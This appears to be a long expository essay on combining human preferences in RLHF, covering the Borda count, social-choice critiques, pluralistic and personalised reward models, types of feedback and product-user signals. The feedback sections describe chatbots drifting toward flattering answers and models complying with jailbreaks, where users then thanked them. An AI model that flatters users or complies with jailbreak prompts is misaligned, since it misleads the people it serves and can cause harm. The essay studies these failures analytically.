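To test whether deliberately varied answers help training, they had GPT-4o label answers to PRISM's prompts as if it were a rater who always favoured one value, then trained Llama models on the labels. With ordinary answers, using DPO to train a small Llama model to favour traditional values had little effect. GPT-4o judged the trained model more traditional than the original in 49% of comparisons when the answers came from one model, and 56% when they came from 21. The figure rose to 81% when the answers came from one model prompted for variety.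 The labelling rule was the same each time, so the gain came from the answers on offer. However, real people are less single-minded than this simulated rater, and GPT-4o did both the labelling and the scoring.

### Sixty against forty

After finding the right people and varied answers for them to compare, a developer still has to combine their choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. But students who qualify for the grant may need that information to afford college.

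In an invented example, 100 raters compare answer A, which gives general tips, with answer B, which explains the grant. Sixty raters slightly prefer A, which is worth 1 more to each of them than B. The other 40 strongly prefer B, which is worth 10 more to each of them than A. Averaged over all 100 people, A brings a gain of 60 × 1 / 100 = 0.6 and B brings 40 × 10 / 100 = 4.0, so B is much better by average benefit.

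But if each rater picks the answer that is better for them, A gets 60 votes and B gets 40. The Bradley-Terry model converts this into a score gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41 in A's favour, and training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The votes would be the same if B were worth only 0.1 more to the 40 who chose B, in which case A really would be the better choice. Collecting more votes of this kind cannot distinguish the two situations.

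Votes can reflect the strength of people's preferences if raters who care little sometimes pick the option they like less. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A with a gain of 1, the other 40 prefer B with a gain of 10, and each chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula. The first group picks A only 73% of the time, while the second almost always picks B, so A gets about 44 votes and B gets about 56. How closely real data resemble this example depends on how often people waver when little is at stake.

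Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. Here it is the student's family income, but it could also be the rater's mood or which set of instructions the rater was following.

### The Borda count

With more than two answers, standard training follows an old voting rule. Under the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, a voter ranking three candidates gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last. Dividing the points by the maximum possible gives the average share of voters who prefer a candidate to each of its rivals. For an answer $y$ among $n$ answers to a prompt:

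$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on a mixed group of raters ranks answers by their Borda counts. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the model can give each answer any score.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the argument and trace its central equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929. As with a single pair, training settles where predictions match the labels on average. With several answers, that means each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one:

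$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \text{Borda}(y)$$

An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts must put the answers in the same order.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which the winner depends on the voting rule. In it, 23 raters rank three answers as follows.

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
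| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant-runoff voting removes C, which has the fewest first places (six), and A then beats B by 12 to 11. A third rule, ranked pairs, compares the answers two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle. The rule drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, so B wins.

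C has the fewest first places, but only four raters put it last. The Borda count tends to favour compromises like this over answers that divide people, which may be what a developer wants from a chatbot that serves everyone. Critics object that the method rewards bland answers.

The winner also depends on which answers are in the set. Without A, B would have beaten C by 13 to 10. Suppose instead that the set holds all three answers plus a paraphrase of C, and raters split evenly between the two versions of C. B beats both versions, so its average win rate rises from 52% to 54%. C's falls from 54% to 53%, and B takes the lead even though no rater's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce near-copies. They describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others in the set, but the developer must then decide how similar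 two answers must be to count as close.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the nine people who rank the answers B, C, A falsely put C last, C drops to 23 points and B wins with 24.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda count still ranks answers by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. The grant example breaks that condition, because income matters far more for one answer than for the other. They also proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from comparisons alone when the raters' circumstances stay hidden. And they warn that averaging could sometimes be dangerous because it gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences.

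### The social-choice criticism

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951, is that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable demands. The rule should handle any set of individual rankings and always produce a consistent group ranking. It should rank A above B if everyone does, and its ranking of A and B should depend only on how people compare those two. It should also not make one person a dictator, whose preferences always decide the group ranking.

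Every workable rule therefore lacks some desirable property. The Borda count lets a third answer affect the order of two others, as the example above shows. Conitzer and colleagues accept that trade-offs are unavoidable, but object that RLHF makes them without anyone deciding which to accept. Even small processing steps can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce several raters' votes on a pair to a single majority verdict. Training on these verdicts ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule, not the Borda count.

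Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley-Terry training can produce a linear reward model that scores B above A even though every rater prefers A. A linear reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The trained model can also contradict the majority on some pairs, even when a ranking exists that would agree with the majority on every pair.

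A linear model can violate a unanimous preference, even though the Borda count always respects one, because the Borda proof lets each answer's score be set independently, while a linear model computes all the scores from the same few weights. Suppose most comparisons depend on length and a single pair depends on courtesy. The weights that best fit the many length comparisons may rank the courtesy pair in the wrong order.

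Ge and colleagues designed an alternative, based on the Copeland rule, that respects both unanimity and majorities. Later work showed that the unanimity failure can also occur in more flexible models, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) examines the trade-offs of imposing these requirements on a reward model. The proofs show that failures are possible, but not how often they occur in products. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that complete agreement among raters is unlikely in practice, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) argues that the unanimity requirement is more realistic when the votes come from a handful of written principles. For ordinary preference labels, the problem in the grant example seems to me more serious, because it requires only two groups of unequal size with unequal stakes.

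### Scores that record disagreement

One response is to keep a single reward model but use it to estimate how much people disagree. The distributional method of Siththaranjan and colleagues gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. A wide range suggests that a hidden factor is affecting the labels.

They tested it on Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward models weren't told which instruction each rater had followed. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The best distributional model did so on 13% when it scored each answer by the low end of its range. On harmless prompts, it picked the more helpful answer 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the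 ordinary model.

The improvement came from the pessimistic scoring. When judged by their average scores, the distributional models scored the harmful answer higher slightly more often than the ordinary model did. Pessimistic scoring gives any strongly dissatisfied group something close to a veto. That makes sense for safety, but on questions of taste it could leave only answers that nobody minds.

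### Models for groups and individuals

Another approach is to give each person the answer they prefer. In the grant example, this yields an average gain of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for giving everyone B and 0.6 for giving everyone A.

A developer can sort raters into groups and train a reward model for each. Feedback from different groups does produce different models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), models trained on liberals' feedback scored higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on women's feedback were less toxic than those trained on men's. The effects held across seven model architectures, but feedback about emotional awareness didn't noticeably change toxicity, or vice versa. Grouping people by demographics is also imprecise. If people differ mostly within countries, as Meta's survey suggests,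 a separate model for each country would miss most of the variation.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains a small set of reward models to match the split among raters, without using fixed groups. If 60% of people prefer A, models with 60% of the total weight should score A higher. To halve the average error, a developer needs at most about twice as many models. A chatbot could then show several answers, or pick one of the models at random for each reply. Random picking keeps variety but loses some of the benefit. In the grant example, it would give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time regardless of who was asking, for an average gain of about 2.0.

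To reach 4.6, the system needs information about each user's tastes. Personal reward models are meant to infer these from a handful of the user's choices, usually by describing the user as a mixture of a few common patterns of taste. This remains difficult. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can predict what suits a particular user, the best frontier model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. The benchmark's own check found that near-perfect accuracy was possible. The results suggest that training aimed at individual tastes is needed, because larger general models don't reliably do better.

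A model that gets better at predicting what each user likes may also learn to confirm what that user already believes, and Halpern and colleagues report calls for limits on personalisation.

### The case for one shared model

People agree on much of what they want from a chatbot. When PRISM's participants rated the importance of various qualities, factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little spread. Ratings varied far more for whether a model should reflect the participant's own values, which averaged 54. A single model can serve everyone where they agree, and developers need to train and test only one.

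It is harder to decide what a shared model should do where people differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues for training it on the average reward across types of user, which in the grant example would favour B. But the developer then needs some information about the types, which anonymous comparisons don't contain.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much a developer can lose by relying on anonymous comparisons. It defines distortion as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit that training delivers, so a distortion of 1 means no loss. The worst-case loss grows when people nearly always pick the option that is better for them, even if it is only slightly better, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer it. When choices are very consistent in this way, standard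 training without a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a worst-case distortion at least about twice that of the best possible method.

That best method is Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't reduce each answer to a single score. It searches for a policy whose answers win, on average, at least half the votes in head-to-head comparisons with any other policy's. When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy chooses among several answers at random. With the 23 raters above, it would give B 64% of the time, A 27% and C, the Borda winner, 9%.

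This guarantee covers the population as a whole. Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that it doesn't extend to subgroups. A minority could still do badly under a policy that is as good as possible on average.

Collecting slightly more data from each rater may help more than a better formula for averaging their answers. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be indifferent or form two camps with strong, opposite views. Distinguishing these cases takes more than one comparison per person, because people in a camp tend to answer related questions consistently and indifferent people don't. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out how many people of each type there are. A developer can use this method only if the dataset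 records which labels came from the same person. PRISM and Community Alignment do, but Anthropic's early dataset doesn't.

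## What comparisons, ratings and corrections can each reveal

A developer who has found the right raters still has to decide what to ask them to do. The raters could pick the better of two replies about a cover letter, score each reply, edit one, or write their own. Each method leaves out some information, and to learn from any of them the developer has to guess how people decide.

### Feedback as a choice

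Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed treating every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. They assume that people are more likely to choose an option the higher its reward, which here means its value to the person choosing. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the reward of option $c$, then

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

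Here $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the best option, and is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the penalty during training. When $\beta$ is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows large, they choose the best option almost every time. With two options and a $\beta$ of 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Some options have no obvious reward. Pressing a stop button isn't valuable in itself, so the developer also has to decide what behaviour each option stands for. Jeon and colleagues worked this out for robots, but the same scheme fits a chatbot:

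| Feedback | What the person chose between | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two answers on the screen | The answer they picked |
| Demonstration | Every answer they could have written | The answer they wrote |
| Correction | Every change they could have made | The answer after their change |
| Stop | Stopping the model or letting it continue | The answer cut short, or the whole answer |
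| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Approving or disapproving | This answer, or the one they had expected |

The options people pass over matter as much as the one they take. If someone tells a robot not to go into the water, the robot could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted that would have told it to stand still, so they probably meant something else.

The developer knows what the options were in a comparison but has to guess them for other forms of feedback. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward. They also point out that people choose which kind of feedback to give. If a user could have edited an answer but stopped it instead, perhaps little of it was worth saving.

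### Three answers worth 1, 2 and 6

Suppose a rater values three answers at 1, 2 and 6. The developer has to work out these values from feedback.

Error-free comparisons reveal the order of the answers but not how much better one is than another. If the third of three answers beats the other two and the second beats the first, the answers could be worth 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 600.

How much better one outcome is than another matters when a model has to take risks. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give an example in which a program can either play safe, for a reward of 0, or take a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. People who compare the outcomes prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing, whatever the prize is worth. But the gamble gains 0.5 on average if the prize is worth 11,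 and loses 0.5 if it is worth 9. Even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons of outcomes therefore can't show whether the program should gamble.

As in the grant example, mistakes can supply the missing information, because people make more of them when two answers are close. With a $\beta$ of 1, raters choose the second answer over the first 73% of the time and the third over the second 98% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are

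$$\ln\frac{0.731}{0.269} \approx 1, \qquad \ln\frac{0.982}{0.018} \approx 4$$

so the second gap is four times the first. The developer still can't tell how large either gap is in absolute terms. Answers worth 2, 4 and 12 would produce the same choices from raters with a $\beta$ of 0.5.

Comparisons can show how much better one answer is than another only if raters make fewer mistakes as the gap grows. If raters clicked at random on a tenth of all pairs and chose correctly on the rest, the better answer would win 95% of the time whatever the gap, so all gaps would look equal. Large gaps are also hard to measure, because raters pick the better answer 98.2% of the time when the gap is 4 and 99.3% when it is 5.

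Now suppose the rater gives a thumbs-up to any answer worth at least 3, so only the third answer gets one. The developer can't tell the first two apart but learns that neither is good enough, which no comparison between them could show. Noise helps the developer distinguish them here too. If the rater follows the formula above with a $\beta$ of 1, the first answer gets a thumbs-up 12% of the time and the second 27%.

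The threshold can also move. Jeon and colleagues cite research showing that people reward and punish according to what they expected. A user who has grown used to answers worth 7 may give the third answer a thumbs-down, even though its quality hasn't changed.

Suppose three answers are worth 1, 2 and 6, but raters can only give scores from 1 to 5. The best answer gets a 5, so its lead over the second-best shrinks from 4 points to 3. An answer worth 9 would also get a 5, though a comparison could still separate it from the 6. Real raters also reach the top of their scales. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) asked people to rate a small model's answers from 1 to 7, and they gave a large share of the answers a 7.

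Corrections and demonstrations can add answers that the model didn't write. If a rater edits the second answer until it is worth 4, the developer gets a better answer and can see which changes improved it. A rater might also write a new answer worth 5. If the developer treats it as the best possible answer, the developer will wrongly rank it above the third. People can only demonstrate what they can write, though they may recognize a better answer when they see one.

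A stop reveals less. It suggests that the rest of the answer wasn't worth having, but not what the person wanted in its place.

### Rating and comparing the same answers

Bansal and colleagues tested whether ratings and comparisons of the same answers agree. For 500 pairs of answers, one group of 13 crowd workers rated each answer separately, and another group of 13 compared the two answers and could call them equal. Four people judged each item. The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one.

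The two methods gave different results for about 59% of pairs. In most of these disagreements (45% of all pairs), one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods favoured different answers in only 14% of all pairs, but that is about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

Some of this disagreement probably came from using different people for each task. Agreement between one person's comparisons and the majority view of three others was only 62.7%, with half credit when just one side called a tie. A fairer test would have the same people do both tasks.

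For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia had raters score two answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then say which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Raters couldn't choose a tie. The team asked for three to five judgments on each pair and kept the three most similar. It discarded pairs on which those three still differed widely and pairs that averaged to a tie, which left 7,118 pairs.

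Here the two methods agreed closely. The difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Some of this agreement may come from raters staying consistent with themselves, since a rater who has just given two answers a 4 and a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. The filtering also increased the agreement. But the result makes it hard to attribute most of the disagreement in the earlier study to the form of the question.

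Comparisons also picked up differences that the ratings missed, because a five-point scale gives many unequal answers the same score. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested these models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must score the better of two answers higher.

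| Labels used for training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

To weight the comparisons, the team multiplied the usual loss for each pair by $m$, which was 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with a clear winner therefore has up to three times the influence of a close one. When the team used $m$ to require a wider gap between the two scores, the result was 91.5, no better than ignoring strength. The strength information that many developers throw away can therefore be worth keeping, depending on how they use it.

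Ratings and weighted comparisons did about equally well. Training on both did slightly better, though chance could account for some of the 0.7-point lead. The raters had also written explanations of their choices. A model trained to write an explanation before its verdict scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for a model trained to give the verdict alone, even though explanations seem to be the richest feedback.

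A model trained on ratings predicts a number between 0 and 4 with a fixed meaning, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. But the team's best comparison-based model gave scores from about −33 to 3, which were meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The form of the question can also affect which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because human labels cost too much. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers from the same small chatbot, and people judged the results against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the chatbot's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated each answer separately, both gains were between 4 and 5 points.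 Comparisons therefore looked like much better training data only when people also judged the results by comparing them.

### Combining several kinds of feedback

The choice formula covers every kind of feedback, so a developer can combine different kinds by multiplying their probabilities and finding the reward that makes the whole record most probable. In the example above, error-free comparisons give the order of the three answers, and thumbs-ups show that only the last is worth 3 or more. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, once the reward is fixed, each piece of feedback is independent of the others.

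Most such experiments use simulated people, whose feedback a program generates from a reward that the researchers know. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, simulated an expert who never makes mistakes teaching a program to navigate a grid. They measured how many possible rewards each kind of feedback ruled out. Demonstrations ruled out the most when there were only five pieces of feedback, but with unlimited feedback comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections and then demonstrations. Stops ruled out the fewest in both cases.

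A single demonstration provides a lot of information because it implies that the expert's route is at least as good as every other route from the same starting point. But demonstrations never show which of two bad routes is worse. Comparisons can rank any two routes, so enough of them can put every route in order. When the expert stops a route partway, that only compares the route with a shortened version of itself.

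Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where demonstrations were the best feedback to request early on and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. OpenAI's raters followed the same order for InstructGPT, writing demonstrations first and comparing answers later. Counting pieces of feedback makes demonstrations look more efficient than they are, though, because writing an answer takes much longer than choosing one.

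Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward uncertain if some things people care about never vary there. For example, if raters see only secular replies to a question about grief, a chatbot's developer may not be able to tell from their feedback whether they would prefer a religious one.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained programs on demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together, again with simulated people. On three small grids, they used 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. They used more feedback on three standard control tasks, up to 256 each of comparisons, ratings and stops plus 32 demonstrations for landing a spacecraft.

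No single kind of feedback was best on all six tasks. The combination of feedback types scored between 93.5 and 100 on each, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 matches a program trained on the true reward. But on the spacecraft task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7 and the combination scored 93.5, so adding more kinds of feedback can make the result worse.

The combination also had more feedback in total. When Baur and colleagues gave every method the same number of labels, mixing kinds of feedback still matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks. On the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better.

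Mixing kinds of feedback was more useful as protection against wrong assumptions. On two of the grids, the team made the simulated people noisier or more erratic than the learning method assumed. Programs trained on one kind of feedback kept 10% to 79% of their original scores. Programs trained on all four kept at least 90% when the wrong assumption was about comparisons, ratings or stops. They kept only 38% to 50% when it was about demonstrations, even though demonstrations were by far the smallest part of the data.

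*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) included some work with real people, but it first used simulated labels on six robot tasks to compare a new ratings method with an older one and with three methods based on comparisons. Each method had the same number of labels. The new method learned faster than all the others on three tasks and reached higher final scores on four. It also needed half as much viewing as the comparison methods, since each comparison involves two clips. But the methods also differed in how they chose clips, so this wasn't a clean test of ratings against comparisons.

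Eight volunteers then gave 100 ratings each on one or both of two tasks. They could use as many rating levels as they liked and chose anywhere from 4 to 12, with some putting just one clip in a level. They also often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores. A 4 from one person clearly doesn't mean the same as a 4 from another, which is a good reason to use comparisons when a developer pools labels from many raters. Even so, programs trained on the volunteers' ratings did nearly as well as those trained on simulated ratings. The volunteers made no comparisons, so the study can't show whether comparisons would have worked better.

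### When people judge by a different rule

More feedback helps only if the developer is right about how people choose. Jeon and colleagues warn that with a wrong model of people, a system may learn a worse reward than its designer could have written by hand. Getting $\beta$ wrong is a mild error if the developer uses only comparisons, because all the scores stretch or shrink together and their order stays the same. If the developer combines several kinds of feedback, a wrong $\beta$ gives one kind too much weight. Being wrong about what people are judging is more serious.

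Knox and colleagues studied this with clips of a program at work. Most methods assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge it by regret, meaning how far the program's decisions fell short of the best ones available:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected total reward from the program's situation at step $t$, and $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the highest expected total if the program takes action $a_t$ there, so the best action adds no regret.

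Suppose a program receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so under the usual assumption people should be indifferent. But the regrets are 0 and 4, because the program in the second clip has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Most people would surely prefer the first clip.

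The gamble from earlier shows the harm in confusing the two rules. Suppose the prize is worth 9, which makes the gamble a bad bet. People who judge decisions will prefer a clip where the program plays safe to one where it gambles and wins. They will also judge winning and losing as equally bad, since the program made the same mistake both times. A developer who thinks these people are judging outcomes will conclude that winning the prize is worth less than nothing.

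A million more comparisons would only make the developer surer of this. The error might go unnoticed at first, because the trained program would correctly avoid the gamble. But if the chance of winning rose to 90%, the gamble would be worth 7.1 on average and the program would still avoid it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake, in which a system learns how good each action was compared with the best one and treats that as the reward for taking it.

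Another weakness of partial return is that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. If the reward for each step rises from −1 to +1, comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same, but a program trained on the new reward will avoid its goal to keep collecting points. The arbitrary zero point is harmless when a reward model scores single answers to the same prompt. Knox and colleagues proved that if people judge by regret and the developer assumes they do, unlimited comparisons lead to a reward whose optimal behaviour is correct, even when people never make mistakes.

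The researchers also hired people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare clips from a simple delivery game. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and rewards learned by assuming that people choose based on regret led to better play. However, the regret model requires people to recognize the best decision, which becomes less likely as tasks get harder.

The distinction has mattered little for chatbots so far, because raters usually judge one answer at a time. It could matter more for long tasks, where a rater comparing two half-finished programming jobs might favour either the one with more working code or the one with the better plan.

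### Training people to fit the formula

Developers can look for a formula that better describes how people judge, or try to get people to judge the way the formula assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using three experiments based on a similar driving game. They wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued.

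In the first experiment, people saw each clip's partial return or regret on screen, and their choices closely followed the corresponding rule. This shows only that the idea can work, because calculating either number requires knowing the reward the developer is trying to learn. In the second, the researchers taught people to apply one of the rules themselves, which also worked well. But when people had to apply what they had learned in a new setting, training in one of the rules had no effect, possibly because the task was too tiring. In the third, the researchers changed only the wording of the question. This is the cheapest method, but its effects were statistically significant only for some rules in some settings.

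Raters may also change how they judge without being trained to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow. Such a rater might choose a blunt reply about a cover letter while personally preferring the kind one. The label would then record how the rater thinks a chatbot should behave, and a developer would be wrong to read it as the rater's own taste.

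## Feedback from product users and public voting sites

Unlike paid raters, most people who use a chatbot aren't thinking about training it. They know what they meant by a request, but they follow no guidelines, and the developer learns only from those who react.

### What products record

Each of the usual signals has at least two plausible readings.

| Action | What it may mean | What else it may mean |
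|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The answer was useful | The answer was pleasant to read |
| Thumbs-down | The answer was wrong | The answer was right but unwelcome |
| Choosing one of two answers | That answer is better | The user clicked either one to get on with the task |
| Asking for a new answer | The first one failed | The user wants several ideas to choose from |
| Rephrasing the request | The model misunderstood | The user has worked out what they want |
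| Editing the answer | The changed parts were bad | The user added facts the model couldn't have known |
| Accepting a suggestion | It was what the user wanted | Accepting and fixing it was quicker than typing |

The side-by-side choice looks most like a rater's preference label, but nobody checks the work. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that ChatGPT's operators can't slip in test questions with known answers, because the users write the questions. Nor can they make people judge the same pair twice. Cai and Li suggest taking the two answers from models of different strength. Attentive users should pick the stronger model more often than not, while people who click at random will split evenly. If careful judges would favour the stronger model in a share $\mu$ of comparisons, and a user's attentiveness is $\eta$, from 0 to 1, the user picks it with probability

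$$P = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time and a half-attentive user picks it 60% of the time. The developer has to estimate $\mu$ separately, for instance by having experts label a few dozen comparisons. Without that estimate, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be either an attentive user comparing two similar models or a careless one comparing very different models.

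The method also needs a long record for each user, because someone clicking at random will still pick the stronger model in seven or more of ten comparisons about 17% of the time. Like checks on how often raters agree, it can wrongly flag users with unusual taste as careless, such as one who reads closely and prefers the weaker model's shorter answers.

### Who responds

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback, and adds that those who do often hold extreme opinions.

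Low response rates do the most damage when they vary with the kind of answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 600 plain answers and 400 flattering ones, and users give a thumbs-up to 1% of the plain answers and 3% of the flattering ones. Plain answers then get 6 thumbs-ups and flattering answers get 12, so flattering answers make up 67% of the positive labels but only 40% of all answers. If the developer trains the next version to imitate the approved answers, and users keep clicking at the same rates, the ratio of flattering to plain answers triples with every round. It goes from 2:3 to 2:1 and then to 6:1, so after two rounds 86% of answers are flattering.

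A careful developer would divide the clicks by the number of answers of each kind shown. That gives 1% for plain answers and 3% for flattering ones, so flattery still looks three times as good. But it's possible that 480 of the 600 people who got plain answers were satisfied (80%), and only 240 of the 400 who got flattering ones (60%). The clicks would be the same if one in 80 satisfied users clicked after a plain answer and one in 20 after a flattering one. The developer can't rule this out from the logs, and would have to ask a random sample of the users who didn't click whether they were satisfied. OpenAI saw how thumbs data can favour agreeable answers in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

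Consent settings also determine whose reactions a developer can use. If one person in ten changes the default setting, a developer can learn from 90% of users when they have to opt out, as in ChatGPT, but only from the 10% who volunteer when they have to opt in, as Anthropic requires for human review.

Researchers outside the companies need other ways to get people to share their data. WildChat, a large public collection of conversations, came from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their logs, so it includes only conversations from people who accepted that trade.

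### Learning from the next message

Users who never click a feedback button still give feedback in their messages, such as "no, shorter" or "that code doesn't run". In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of chats from Chatbot Arena, a site where people test models. They distinguished praise from four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out and explaining the fix, and asking for something that was missing. They labelled 108 conversations by hand. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of the 74 conversations from LMSYS and 30 of the 34 from WildChat, but the feedback was rarely praise.

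Labelling by hand doesn't scale, so they had GPT-4o-mini find the feedback. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained any. Training data built from such output will include many mistakes.

Praise was a risky training signal even when the detector found it. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average, and many came from people who tried to trick the model into harmful answers and thanked it when it complied. A developer who rewarded every answer that users gave thanks for would reward some harmful answers.

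Liu and colleagues then tried several ways of training two older small models, Vicuna and Mistral. One method rewarded praised answers and penalised criticised ones. The others had the stronger GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the small models to imitate, either to random requests or to requests that had drawn a complaint. In one version, GPT-4o-mini could also read the complaint. The team tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions that people wrote for the purpose, and on 500 longer, harder requests from real users in WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

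| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to criticised requests | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

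Using the complaint gave the best scores on the short questions, but it did much worse than ordinary imitation on the hard requests and left Vicuna below its starting point there. Most of the gain on WildBench came from copying a stronger model, which didn't require complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that users already spell out what they want in WildBench requests, so a model trained to infer unstated preferences follows those requests less closely. This is plausible given how the training data is built. If someone asks for a cover letter and then writes "make it more formal", the revised letter becomes the target answer to the first request, which didn't mention formality. The model can then learn to write formal cover letters even for users who don't want them.

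### Complaints as rejected answers

DRIFT uses a complaint only as evidence against the answer that prompted it. It starts from WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 labelled for user satisfaction. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction. GPT-4 derived its labelling criteria from conversations where users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, so this implicit signal still depends partly on the small group who click.

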